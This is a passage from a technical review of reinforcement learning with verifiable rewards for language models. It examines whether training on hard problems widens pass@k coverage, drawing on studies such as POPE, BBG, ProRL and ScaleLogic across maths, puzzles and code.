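If problems count as hard when the model fails all of only 8 attempts, the hard set includes many that the model can solve. On MATH-500, the base model that Chen and colleagues used leaves 11.8% of problems unsolved after 8 attempts but only 3.8% after 256, so it can solve about two thirds of the problems that look hard at 8 attempts. Using more attempts reduces this error. When a model solves a problem 5% of the time, it fails every attempt in 66% of groups of 8 but only 19% of groups of 32.

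A base model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. When *POPE* sampled again from the base model on its set of hard problems, the model solved 7.4% of them within 16 attempts. A model that solved each problem an average of once in 200 attempts would get about the same result, and it would have a 53% chance of failing any given problem 128 times in a row.

A short token limit can also make an easy problem look hard. *POPE* notes that models learn such problems fairly easily by shortening their reasoning. A gain on these problems is therefore weak evidence about exploration.

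Problems' labels as solved or unsolved also change during training. In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of 1,024 training problems 64 times. Over a short stretch of training, about 120 problems went from unsolved to solved, and about 116 went from solved to unsolved.

### Selecting problems and measuring again

The general procedure has four steps:

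1. Sample a fixed number of answers to each problem from the current model, and check them.
2. Choose a band of success rates, such as 0 correct out of 8.
3. Train only on the problems in that band.
4. Measure again, because some problems have left the band and others have entered it.

Chen and colleagues repeat the cycle at every training step, using rollouts the step already needs. The model still has to answer the problems that the method then discards, so the method saves computation only on the updates.

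Cai and colleagues measure problem difficulty before each of three training rounds. They draw up to 256 answers per problem, three times, and record which attempt first gives a correct answer. A problem is "Easy" if the first answer is correct, "Medium" if a correct one appears by the 8th attempt, "Hard" by the 32nd, "Frontier" by the 256th, and "Beyond" if none appears. For their roughly 1,950 training problems, this can take 1.5 million answers per round.

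The hardest problems are not necessarily the best for training. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) compared training sets with different difficulty cut-offs. Adding harder problems almost always improved the results as long as the base model solved them occasionally. Sets of problems that it never solved gave results that varied from one model and benchmark to another.

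### The overtraining study

Chen and colleagues argue that most RLVR updates are wasted, or worse, if the aim is to widen coverage. For a problem that the model solves with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises pass@k at the rate

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial p}\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

At $k = 256$, this rate is about 198 when $p$ is 0.1% and practically zero when $p$ is 1/8. They reason that once a problem has produced one correct answer in 8 rollouts, further training on it cannot noticeably raise pass@256 but can still concentrate the model on a few ways of answering. They call such updates overtraining.

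The reasoning assumes that one success in eight attempts means a true success rate of 1/8, but the true rate can be much lower. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem still gets a correct answer in 1.6% of groups of eight, and its pass@256 on that problem is only about 0.40. Reinforcing that rare correct answer is one of the most useful ways training can improve coverage.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 8 rollouts per problem, for 140 steps (about 20 passes through the data). Each method was run once. Under standard training, most of the benefit came early. Between the 5th and 20th passes, average pass@1 on Minerva and OlympiadBench rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

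The researchers then followed individual problems from AIME 2025, Minerva and OlympiadBench, 976 in all. The base model solved 711 of them within 256 attempts and failed 265. After two passes, the model in training solved 70 of those 265. By the end, only 38 were solved, and 152 of the 711 had dropped out. The table sorts the final gains and losses by how many correct answers the successful model gave:

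| Correct answers out of 256 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 38 | 152 |
| At least 2 | 17 | 91 |
| At least 5 | 3 | 32 |

If a problem's success rate had not changed, and the two models together gave $c$ correct answers, the chance that all of them came from one particular model would be

$$\binom{256}{c} \Big/ \binom{512}{c}$$

This is 50% for one correct answer and 3% for five. The losses are therefore mostly too large to be noise, but the gains are less certain. The 265 problems were selected because the base model had failed them, so a second batch from the same base model would also have solved some. The paper reports no such control. Of the 265 problems, 68 were solved at two or more consecutive checkpoints, but an unchanged success rate of 0.5% would often produce that too.

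Some of the gains may come from scoring. The base model solves about 530 OlympiadBench problems in the paper's main results, which accept a correct answer in any boxed expression, but only 481 in the problem-by-problem analysis. If the analysis applied a stricter rule, the base model had solved some of the "unsolvable" problems, but in an unexpected format.

### Learning from groups with no correct answer

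To test the argument, Chen and colleagues grouped problems by whether exactly 0, 1, 4 or 8 of 8 rollouts were correct, and restricted updates to one group at a time. Training on problems with no correct rollouts raised pass@256 above the base model's on two difficult benchmarks. Training on the other groups tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of correct rollouts. The paper shows the size of these changes only in a chart.

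The successful run trained the model only on wrong answers. Each wrong answer received a fixed reward of −1, as in negative-sample reinforcement (NSR), even when the whole group failed. The run excluded a problem from a step as soon as one of its rollouts was correct, so the training amounted to NSR on problems that the model had just failed eight times.

The comparison between groups is hard to interpret because the experiment varied the kind of feedback together with the difficulty. On problems with 0 correct rollouts, every update penalizes a wrong answer, and on problems with 8, every update rewards a right one. NSR on all problems had already preserved pass@256 on MATH, while only rewarding right answers had lowered it. A run that penalized wrong answers on problems of every difficulty would have separated the effect of feedback from that of difficulty, but the paper does not include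 one.

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a practical method, Bayesian Boundary Gating (BBG). It allows for the uncertainty in a count of 8 rollouts by averaging the rate $k(1-p)^{k-1}$ over all values of $p$ that could have produced the count:

$$u(m) = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Beta}(m+1,\; n-m+1)}\bigl[k(1-p)^{k-1}\bigr]$$

where $m$ of $n$ rollouts are correct. With $n = 8$ and $k = 16$, the relative weights are 67% for a problem with no correct rollout, 23% for one, 7% for two and 2% for three. BBG skips problems with four or more. It also gives right answers a weight of 0.3, in the manner of Weighted-REINFORCE. Each cell below gives pass@1 and then pass@256, in percent:

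| Benchmark | Problems | Base model | Weighted-REINFORCE | BBG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 675 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
| Minerva | 272 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

BBG kept most of the single-attempt gain and avoided the loss at 256 attempts. But on the three larger benchmarks, it solved only about as many problems as the base model. Its only clear lead was three problems, on AIME 2025. Stopping Weighted-REINFORCE after five passes also recovered much of the lost coverage, with a pass@256 of 77.4% on OlympiadBench and 79.4% on Minerva.

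Zhu, Liu and colleagues also penalize answers in groups where every answer fails, but they vary the penalty. In their runs, the model was more uncertain near the beginning of failed answers to problems it was about to solve. They measured this as the ratio of the model's average number of plausible next tokens in the first fifth of an answer to its average over the whole answer. They penalize a failure more heavily when this ratio is high, reasoning that the model is easier to redirect where it is uncertain. They report pass@256 gains of 10.0 points on AIME 2024 and 6.6 on AIME 2025, equivalent to three and two more problems solved.

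### Where training stalls

Hard-only training looks less promising with ordinary GRPO. *POPE* (January 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 problems that it had failed 128 times each. Pass@16 on these problems rose from 7.4% to 32.9%, so training made some progress, but about two thirds of them remained unsolved within 16 attempts.

The usual ways of encouraging exploration did not help. An entropy bonus combined with a KL penalty left the number of solvable problems about the same and made entropy explode. Raising the upper clipping bound had a similar effect. Training directly for pass@k did worse than ordinary training.

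Even the rise to 32.9% is weak evidence of wider coverage, because the published comparison stops at 16 attempts per problem. The base model succeeded on 0.57% of attempts. If those successes were spread evenly over the problems, it would solve about three quarters of them within 256 attempts.

Zhu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, found similar obstacles in competitive programming. Their starting model was a version of Qwen2.5-32B that had learned from answers by DeepSeek-R1. They trained it with GRPO on just four problems for 60 steps, with 8 rollouts each:

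| Problem | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after 60 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 36.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 15.6% and 22% | About 80% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The model made no progress on the fourth problem, although its accuracy there started at 12.5%, about the same as on the first problem and close to that on the second. At 12.5%, one rollout in eight is correct on average, so a lack of successes does not explain the result. Starting accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model will learn a problem.

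The model learned the first problem more slowly when the researchers trained it on that problem alone than when they trained it on all four. Other problems can therefore help as well as interfere, as the related pair in the *POPE* experiments also showed. More rollouts sped up learning on a single problem, which is consistent with the reasoning behind BroRL's larger groups.

Based on these runs, Zhu, Cai and colleagues developed a two-stage recipe. The first stage trains on about 9,000 problems of mixed difficulty. The second uses far more rollouts per problem and narrows the training set from the 72 hardest problems to the hardest 50 and then 25. Single-attempt accuracy on 33 new Codeforces problems rose from 11.5% to 18.2%. But the starting model had already solved 24.2% of them within 10 attempts, so the gain could come entirely from problems it could already solve some of the time.

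### Solutions supplied from outside

If a model cannot find a first success by itself, developers can give it part of a solution. *POPE*, short for Privileged On-Policy Exploration, does this with solutions from people or other sources:

1. Cut the written solution to a hard problem at several points, and find the shortest opening from which the base model reaches the right answer at least once.
2. Add that opening to the problem, with an instruction to continue from it. If no opening works, use a random one shorter than a quarter of the solution.
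3. Train with GRPO on equal numbers of problems with and without this help.

The model never trains on the supplied text itself, only on its own continuations. All tests are without help. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@16, in percent, with the first column measured on the training problems:

| Training | Hard problems | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.6 / 7.4 | 48.1 / 77.3 | 29.1 / 53.0 |
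| Hard problems | 13.6 / 32.9 | 49.6 / 81.4 | 31.0 / 63.8 |
| Hard problems with openings (POPE) | 15.5 / 42.5 | 53.1 / 82.6 | 37.8 / 67.5 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 / 25.1 | 61.9 / 83.8 | 37.0 / 60.1 |
| The same with openings | 14.0 / 36.4 | 62.0 / 84.3 | 40.5 / 70.4 |
| Fine-tuning on full solutions | 2.0 / 12.4 | 33.9 / 64.1 | 24.5 / 48.1 |

The openings raised pass@16 on the hard problems by almost 10 points. The paper attributes this to the model often restating and re-examining the supplied steps, so that it learns to succeed from positions it can also reach unaided. In a test that supports this explanation, the instruction forbade the model to repeat the supplied steps, and the model then did better when given those steps but worse without them.

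Cai and colleagues use a teacher model instead. In each round they select 20 to 43 problems near the limit of what the model being trained can solve, fine-tune it on the teacher's worked solutions, and then run GRPO on problems in a chosen range of difficulty. They tested five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Their method raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The base models left 538 problems unsolved, counting a problem once for each model that failed to solve it. The trained models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that the base models had solved.

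Several details weaken this result. The baselines are surprisingly low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, solved only 15.2% of MATH500 on the first attempt and 5 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in 256 attempts. The older Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 64.5% of MATH500 when Chen and colleagues tested it. Cut-off answers or a strict answer format could explain the low scores, and training may have fixed those problems rather than extended the model's abilities. Three pass@256 scores are also 10 points lower in the paper's appendix than in its main table, and with the lower scores the average gain is about 7.8 points. No run used the teacher's solutions without reinforcement learning, so the contribution of each is unknown.

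### Why supplied text is not exploration

To solve a problem unaided, a model has to come up with a useful beginning and then finish the solution. If $z$ is such a beginning for problem $x$,

$$P(\text{right} \mid x) \;\ge\; P(z \mid x)\; P(\text{right} \mid x, z)$$

Suppose a model writes the key step once in 10,000 attempts and completes the solution from there 10% of the time. It then succeeds this way once in 100,000 attempts, so a group of eight rollouts has a less than 0.01% chance of including a success. If the model is given the step, that chance rises to 57%. Training can then improve the 10% completion rate, but a person or another model found the step.

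If a model trained with help later does better without it, the gain is real and may be useful. It shows that the model has learned to use what it was given, much as a distilled model does, but not that it could have found the same solution by searching. The relevant result for search in the *POPE* table is the run on hard problems without openings. The difference between that run and the one with openings measures what the help added.

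A small hint can help a model solve problems it otherwise fails. *MagicBeanStalk* (2026) took 98 mathematics problems on which a model's success rate was zero and added to each prompt one simpler subproblem derived from stronger models' solutions. Without further training, the model solved 78 of the problems at least once, with an average accuracy of 46.9%.

Outside text can also help without carrying useful information. In *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026), Shen, Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B spend a fifth of its training continuing solutions begun by the smaller Gemma-2-2B. Most of these openings were unhelpful or misleading, but they pushed the model away from its habitual answers. Average pass@128 was 70.7%, compared with 67.8% for GRPO and 72.2% for the base model, so the method prevented part of the loss seen with GRPO but did not improve on the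 base model.

### Wrong answer keys, memorization and forgetting

Selecting unsolved problems also selects problems with wrong reference answers. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 problems have a wrong reference answer, and that the model solves 95% of the others within 256 attempts. The unsolved set then contains 490 correctly labelled problems and up to 200 mislabelled ones, so the error rate rises from 2% to as much as 29%. With a fixed penalty for failure, training penalizes right answers to the mislabelled problems, and the filter keeps selecting them. With GRPO, the mislabelled problems have no effect until the model happens to give the wrong reference answer, which then receives a large reward.

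Estimates of the damage from wrong labels vary. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) found good results with 60% random wrong labels, but at 90% the model did worse than one trained on a single correctly labelled problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) measured losses with as little as 20% to 30% wrong labels. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen tolerated up to 70% on mathematics, while Llama degraded at 50%. Wrong labels are especially harmful to coverage when they match wrong answers the model tends to give. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of such studies, these labels can push pass@k below the base model's at every $k$ above 1. Anyone training on unsolved problems should therefore check the reference answers first.

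Training on a small set of problems can lead a model to memorize them. When Zhu, Cai and colleagues skipped the first stage and trained only on the hard problems, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 69.1% on LiveCodeBench V6, the set that supplied those problems, but fell slightly, from 57.8% to 55.0%, on 32 new LeetCode problems. Fine-tuning on complete solutions makes memorization more likely. *POPE* reports that several passes over the human solutions made the model memorize them and left it with too little variety for later reinforcement learning.

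Long training on hard problems can also make a model forget easier ones. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* demonstrates this with a small image classifier first trained on many examples of some handwritten digits and few of others. Further training with GRPO on the common digits reduced coverage. GRPO on the rare digits raised pass@k at first, but pass@k later declined as the network forgot the common ones. The paper reports the same trade-off in language models, where hard problems contributed most to new coverage but prolonged training on them damaged performance on easy ones.

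Mixing easy problems back in helps prevent forgetting but brings back the interference that hard-only training was meant to avoid. In the *POPE* experiments, adding 1,000 easy problems raised pass@1 on AIME 2025 from 49.6% to 61.9% but lowered it on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%. When the mixture also included solution openings, the model reached 62.0% on AIME 2025 and 14.0% on the hard problems.

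## Which tasks show gains

Most tests of the four remedies use mathematics, where base models often solve the great majority of problems within a few hundred attempts. Puzzles, programming and artificial logic tasks leave more room for improvement. The clearest gains in coverage are on these tasks, but so are some clear losses.

### Puzzles

Wu and colleagues plotted pass@k for the first released version of ProRL and its base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on 15 puzzle settings from Reasoning Gym. The choice of puzzles should have favoured ProRL. It had trained on 96 tasks from the same collection, and the test concentrated on puzzles that its developers had described as hard for the base model. The table shows nine of the 15 settings, with scores in percent:

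| Puzzle | Base, k = 1 | ProRL, k = 1 | Largest k | Base, largest k | ProRL, largest k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, hard | 12.0 | 96.0 | 2,048 | 100 | 100 |
| Dice probabilities | 0.0 | 18.0 | 8,192 | 100 | 100 |
| Palindromes | 15.4 | 92.3 | 1,024 | 100 | 100 |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0.0 | 88.1 | 4,096 | 90.1 | 100 |
| arc_1d | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2,048 | 57.0 | 68.0 |
| boxnet | 2.4 | 9.7 | 16,384 | 34.5 | 49.2 |
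| Leg counting | 4.0 | 28.0 | 1,024 | 40.0 | 30.0 |
| Family relationships | 14.0 | 84.0 | 1,024 | 100 | 88.0 |
| Powers of numbers | 46.5 | 62.4 | 1,024 | 100 | 90.1 |

In nine of the 15 settings, including the first three rows, both models eventually solved every problem. In graph colouring, a model must colour the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. ProRL solved 96% of the hard version on the first attempt, but the base model also reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. Training made solutions to these problems far easier to obtain but did not let the model solve any new ones.

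The dice puzzles show how much the measured gain can depend on the number of attempts. ProRL solved all of them within 32 attempts. The base model had solved only 48% after 1,024 attempts but all of them after 8,192, so a test limited to 1,024 would have shown a large gain in coverage.

In three settings, ProRL still led the base model at the highest number of attempts tested, but the leads differ in strength. On graphs with 20 vertices, the base model was still improving quickly, from 41% at 1,024 attempts to 90% at 4,096, so it might well catch up with more attempts. On arc_1d, where the model infers a rule from rows of digits, ProRL's lead shrank from 30 points at 32 attempts to 11 at 2,048. The best evidence in this set that prolonged training widened coverage comes from boxnet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets, where the lead stayed between 13 and 15 points from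 2,048 attempts to 16,384.

The last three rows show losses. ProRL led on leg counting until both models reached 30% at 128 attempts. It then stayed at 30% while the base model rose to 40%. The base model solved every family relationships problem, so ProRL cannot have gained any, and ProRL failed on 12%. On powers of numbers, ProRL's score did not change between 8 and 1,024 attempts, which suggests it kept making the same mistakes on the remaining problems.

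Some late points on these curves are hard to explain by extra attempts alone. If $x$ is the chance that $k$ attempts at a problem all fail, doubling the attempts adds $x - x^2$ to its pass@k, and doubling them again adds $x^2 - x^4$. The second gain is at most twice the first. But on arc_1d, ProRL's score rose by 0.1 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts and by 10.2 points between 1,024 and 2,048. On 20-vertex graphs, the base model's score rose by 4 points and then by 36 over the same two doublings. Chance or some change in the test must account for much of these jumps, so the exact number of attempts a base model needs to catch up is uncertain.

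### More reliable steps and better formatting

Wu and colleagues suggest two reasons why training might help on the puzzles where ProRL kept its lead. One is that the base model can do the individual steps but rarely gets all of them right in one answer. Suppose a colouring takes 20 correct choices. A model that makes each choice correctly 70% of the time completes the colouring in 0.08% of attempts, while one that is correct 99% of the time completes it in 82%. The first model still has about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once in 2,048 attempts. These invented numbers resemble the results for 20-vertex graphs, where the base model solved none at first but 76% within 2,048 attempts.

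The other reason is formatting. According to *Scaling Up RL*, ProRL's starting model scored poorly even on simple algebra and arithmetic puzzles because it put its answers in the boxes used for mathematics instead of the tags required by the puzzle instructions. After training, it scored well on these puzzles. *Scaling Up RL* does not give the starting model's score with the format corrected, so it is unknown how much of the 54.8-point gain on puzzles came from formatting.

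Format errors can greatly lower a first-attempt score. If a model solves a puzzle 60% of the time but uses the right tags in only 5% of its answers, it will score about 3%. Learning to use the tags would raise the score to 60% with no improvement in reasoning. Allowing many attempts reduces this distortion if the model sometimes uses the right tags, but not if it never does.

To limit the problem, Wu and colleagues looked for answers first in the tags, then in a box, and finally in the text after the model's reasoning. They also repaired common mismatches:

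- For prime factorizations, they wrote out powers as repeated multiplication.
- For palindromes, they removed spaces between letters.
- For arc_1d, they inserted spaces between digits.
- For boxnet, they cleaned up the structured lists in which the model had to write its plan.

ProRL still led on arc_1d and boxnet after these repairs, so the most obvious format errors cannot explain its leads. Less common errors might still contribute, especially on boxnet, which has the most complicated format.

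### Programming

In programming, where lucky guesses are unlikely, Wu and colleagues gave ProRL and its base model 2,048 attempts at each problem in three sets:

| Benchmark | Problems | Base model | ProRL | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench coding | 128 | 62.5% | 56.2% | 5 | 13 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 323 | 46.4% | 43.0% | 10 | 21 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 131 | 43.5% | 42.0% | 1 | 3 |

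ProRL lost more problems than it gained on every set, although it had trained on programming problems too. Its net loss of 21 problems is about three times what chance alone would typically produce. Two larger models, both starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had smaller net losses on the same problems with the same number of attempts. AceReason-Nemotron-7B gained 7 and lost 9, while Skywork-OR1-7B gained 7 and lost 12.

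The programming tests discussed earlier, from *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), used HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which together contain 542 mostly short problems. The paper compared ProRL and DeepScaleR with their shared 1.5B base model. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, it found no statistically supported loss for either model up to 64 attempts, but with a limit of 2,000, both scored below the base model at every $k$.

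The 8,000-token result is compatible with the losses on LiveCodeBench, because sixty-four attempts are too few to reveal many rare solutions and the problems were different. Yang also measured how much success rates after training varied among problems that the base model had solved equally often. The standard deviation was 0.19 for ProRL and 0.08 for DeepScaleR, which was trained only on mathematics. ProRL's training thus affected programming problems less evenly than DeepScaleR's did, which tends to lower pass@k at large $k$.

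### Mathematics, science and images

ProRL solved 83.3% of the AIME 2024 problems within 8,192 attempts, while its base model solved 93.3%, a difference of three problems out of 30. Minerva provides stronger evidence of a loss. Of its 272 problems, ProRL failed on 22 that the base model solved, and it solved no new ones. Both models solved nearly all of the easier MATH-500 and AMC 2023 problems, which left little room for a gain.

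ProRL also lost more than it gained on SciBench, a set of university-level science problems. With 2,048 attempts per problem, it gained 10 of 692 problems and lost 35. Wu and colleagues tested a 7B model that reads images on 1,304 visual mathematics problems, with 8,192 attempts at each. Compared with the version from before its reinforcement learning, the model gained three problems and lost four, which is effectively no change.

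Reported gains in mathematics come mostly from AIME 2025, where models trained with NSR, Weighted-REINFORCE, BBG and GRPO-N each solved two to six more problems than their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, within 256 attempts. None of these methods showed a clear gain on a larger problem set. The four results do not independently confirm one another because they use the same base model and the same 30 problems.

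### Logic problems of controlled depth

Ordinary benchmarks mix easy and hard problems and may overlap with what a model saw in pretraining. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids both issues with ScaleLogic, a generator of artificial logic problems. Each problem lists facts and rules about people with made-up properties, then gives four possible conclusions, only one of which follows.

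The generator builds each problem backwards:

1. It starts from the four conclusions and adds the premises needed to prove each one.
2. It repeats this for the new premises until the proofs reach a chosen depth $D$.
3. It breaks three of the four proofs by removing or altering one fact or rule in each.
4. It replaces the properties with random five-letter strings and shuffles the facts, so that the model cannot rely on knowledge of the world or on the order of the text.

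Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, with its thinking mode off, using DAPO and eight rollouts per problem. They counted the training steps $T$ that the model needed to reach 90% accuracy on new problems. The results closely followed a power law, $T \propto D^{\gamma}$, whose exponent grew as they allowed more kinds of rule:

| Rules allowed | Exponent γ | Extra training when depth doubles |
|---|---|---|
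| "If–then" only | 1.05 | 2.1 times as much |
| Also "and" | 1.67 | 3.2 times |
| Also "not" | 1.77 | 3.4 times |
| Also "or" | 2.11 | 4.3 times |
| Also "for all" | 2.60 | 6.1 times |

Deeper reasoning therefore took more training, but the models could still learn it over the depths tested. They also solved problems deeper than those they had trained on. With all five kinds of rule, though, the accuracy of the models trained at the greatest depths fell to chance at about three times their training depth.

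Training only on the deepest problems was the least efficient approach. In the setting with "if–then" and "and", the exponent was 2.36 for hard-only training, 1.70 for an even mixture of depths and 1.33 for a curriculum that gradually increased the depth. Wang and colleagues suggest that shallow problems help the model develop useful reasoning habits. Guessing may also have made hard-only training less efficient. A model that picks one of four options at random gets at least one right answer in 90% of groups of eight attempts, so training on problems it cannot yet solve would often reward lucky guesses.

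The same multiple-choice format makes it hard to test coverage. A model that guesses at random has a 99% chance of choosing the right option at least once in 16 attempts, so any base model would appear to solve nearly every problem. The study shows that training can make deep reasoning reliable on a single attempt. Researchers would have to check the proofs, not just the chosen options, to find out whether the base model could occasionally produce the same ones.

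The skill also carried over to other tasks. After training with all five kinds of rule, average single-attempt accuracy on eight mathematics, science and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 49.4% to 60.1%. Training with "if–then" rules alone levelled off at about 52%.

### Combining skills the model already has

Random words keep a model from recalling facts, but Qwen3-4B had certainly encountered if–then reasoning before. Two experiments described earlier give better evidence about new coverage because they also control which skills the model has learned. In the artificial string language of Abdulsalam and colleagues, the trained model gained coverage by combining rules it had already learned into single steps. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, the gain lasted only when the starting model had learned the component skills but had not memorized examples of the combined task. Together,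 the two studies suggest that training is most likely to make new problems solvable when the model has learned the parts of a task but has had little practice combining them.

### Are gains largest where pretraining was thinnest?

Some researchers think RLVR widens coverage mainly in areas where base models had little training. If so, gains should be larger outside mathematics. None of the tests on public models measured how much pretraining data covered each task. The best available substitutes are the type of task and the base model's success rate, though the success rate also depends on how hard the task is.

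In the results of Wu and colleagues, the second version of ProRL solved similar shares of the problems that its base model had left unsolved in mathematics (9 of 136, or 6.6%) and outside it (39 of 705, or 5.5%). The gains appear larger outside mathematics when measured as a share of all the problems the trained model solved (3.6%, compared with 0.7% in mathematics). That comparison is less fair because the base model had left far more problems unsolved outside mathematics.

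The same calculation for five other trained models gives a mixed picture. The last column leaves out SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, because reasoning practice can hardly supply a missing fact:

| Trained model | Mathematics | Other tasks | Other tasks without factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 (1.5B) | 5 of 136 (3.7%) | 31 of 705 (4.4%) | 28 of 373 (7.5%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 5 of 107 (4.7%) | 23 of 526 (4.4%) | 13 of 260 (5.0%) |
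| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2 of 107 (1.9%) | 24 of 526 (4.6%) | 11 of 260 (4.2%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 5 of 107 (4.7%) | 3 of 402 (0.7%) | 2 of 86 (2.3%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 8 of 128 (6.3%) | 8 of 325 (2.5%) | 5 of 56 (8.9%) |

Three of the five models gained a larger share in mathematics than outside it when factual questions are included. When those questions are excluded, four of the five gained a larger share outside mathematics, but most of the differences are small and the counts are low. Some of the gains would also appear if the base model had a second set of attempts. The second version of ProRL also lost a larger share of the problems its base model had solved outside mathematics (9.8%) than in mathematics (4.4%). Its training therefore changed more results in the less familiar areas, in both directions.

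Low base-model accuracy does not reliably predict a lasting lead on individual puzzles either. ProRL's lasting leads on boxnet and arc_1d fit the hypothesis, since the base model solved only 1% to 2% of these puzzles on the first attempt. But ProRL ended up behind on leg counting, where the base model started at 4%, and its lead disappeared on the dice puzzles, where the base model started at zero.

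Reinforcement learning can also fail when the model starts with too little skill or knowledge. *Scaling Up RL* reports that the model often made no meaningful progress on the harder puzzle categories, including abstract patterns and games. It attributes this to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggests further fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The results therefore better fit the narrower hypothesis that gains are most likely on tasks the model seldom completes but whose parts it can already do.

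### Results by task

The base models in the table are DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B (A), Qwen2.5-Math-7B (B), Qwen3-4B with its thinking mode off (C) and a small model trained from scratch (D). Where two scores appear, the trained model's comes first.

| Task | Base model | Intervention | Largest k | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard graph colouring | A | ProRL | 2,048 | Level at 100% |
| 20-vertex graph colouring | A | ProRL | 4,096 | Gain, 100% to 90%, but narrowing |
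| arc_1d | A | ProRL | 2,048 | Gain, 68% to 57% |
| boxnet | A | ProRL | 16,384 | Gain, 49% to 35% |
| Leg counting | A | ProRL | 1,024 | Loss, 30% to 40% |
| AIME 2024 | A | ProRL | 8,192 | Loss, 83.3% to 93.3% |
| LiveBench coding and LiveCodeBench | A | ProRL | 2,048 | Loss, 16 problems gained and 37 lost |
| HumanEval+ and MBPP+, 8,000 tokens | A | ProRL | 64 | First-attempt gain, no supported later loss |
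| Five mathematics benchmarks | B | GRPO with Clip-Cov | 64 | Small gain, 725 to 707 of 872 problems |
| MATH | B | NSR | 256 | Level at 96.9% |
| OlympiadBench | B | BBG, mostly on hard problems | 256 | Level at 78.5% |
| Artificial logic, four options | C | DAPO at increasing depths | 1 | 90% accuracy reached, coverage not measured |
| Artificial string language | D | GRPO | 16 trained, 1,024 base | Gain on problems that need shorter solutions |

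## Exploration or easier access to pretrained knowledge

If a trained model solves more problems than its base model within the same number of attempts, there are three possible explanations:

- **Search.** During training, the model happened on correct solutions that the base model would almost never have sampled, and rewards then made them common.
- **Combination.** The base model could carry out each step of a solution but hardly ever put all the steps together in one answer. Training made the complete sequence likely.
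- **Switching.** The base model already had a suitable format, way of reasoning or memorized answer, but seldom used it with the test prompt. Training made it the default.

The four remedies are meant to encourage search and combination, while switching only makes an existing ability easier to use. A single run can involve all three, so in practice we need to ask how much of a gain comes from each.

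### What "outside the base model's support" can mean

A model's support is the set of answers to which it gives a nonzero probability. Before a cut-off such as top-p is applied, this set includes every possible answer, so exploration cannot literally reach solutions outside the base model's support, although researchers sometimes describe it that way. Even a model that picked uniformly among 100,000 tokens would have a 1 in $10^{1000}$ chance of writing any given 200-token proof. If being able to solve a problem only meant having the solution in its support, pretraining would add nothing to what an untrained model can do.

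A practical definition needs a threshold. Wu and colleagues call a problem accessible if a single sampled answer has more than a chosen probability $\epsilon$ of being correct. The choice of $\epsilon$ depends on how much sampling an evaluator can afford. A model with success rate $s$ needs about $3/s$ attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. In mathematics, ProRL's base model wrote 10,422 tokens per answer on average, which gives these costs for a single problem:

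| Success rate | Attempts needed | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 31 million |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 31 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 31 trillion |

A problem can cross the threshold even if training only raises the probability of solutions the base model could already produce. In the idealized KL-regularized training described earlier, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$. If that factor is 1,000, a success rate of 1 in 100,000 rises to about 1%, and pass@256 rises from 0.3% to 92%. Wu and colleagues show that this training leaves the relative frequencies of the different correct solutions unchanged.

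However, a real run can only reinforce answers that it samples, and a solution this rare would appear once in 100,000 rollouts on average. A model can more easily learn the steps of a solution separately and then combine them. Suppose a problem requires two steps and the base model gets each right once in 300 attempts, so it gets both right once in 90,000. Easier problems that need only one of the steps produce a success about every 300 rollouts. If training on them makes each step succeed a third of the time, the model will solve the harder problem in one attempt out of nine, even if it never solved it during training.

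### Sampling the base model more often

The most direct test is to give the base model many more attempts. If it solves the problem, training made the solution more frequent but did not create it. If it keeps failing, the failures only put an upper limit on its success rate, which may still be above zero.

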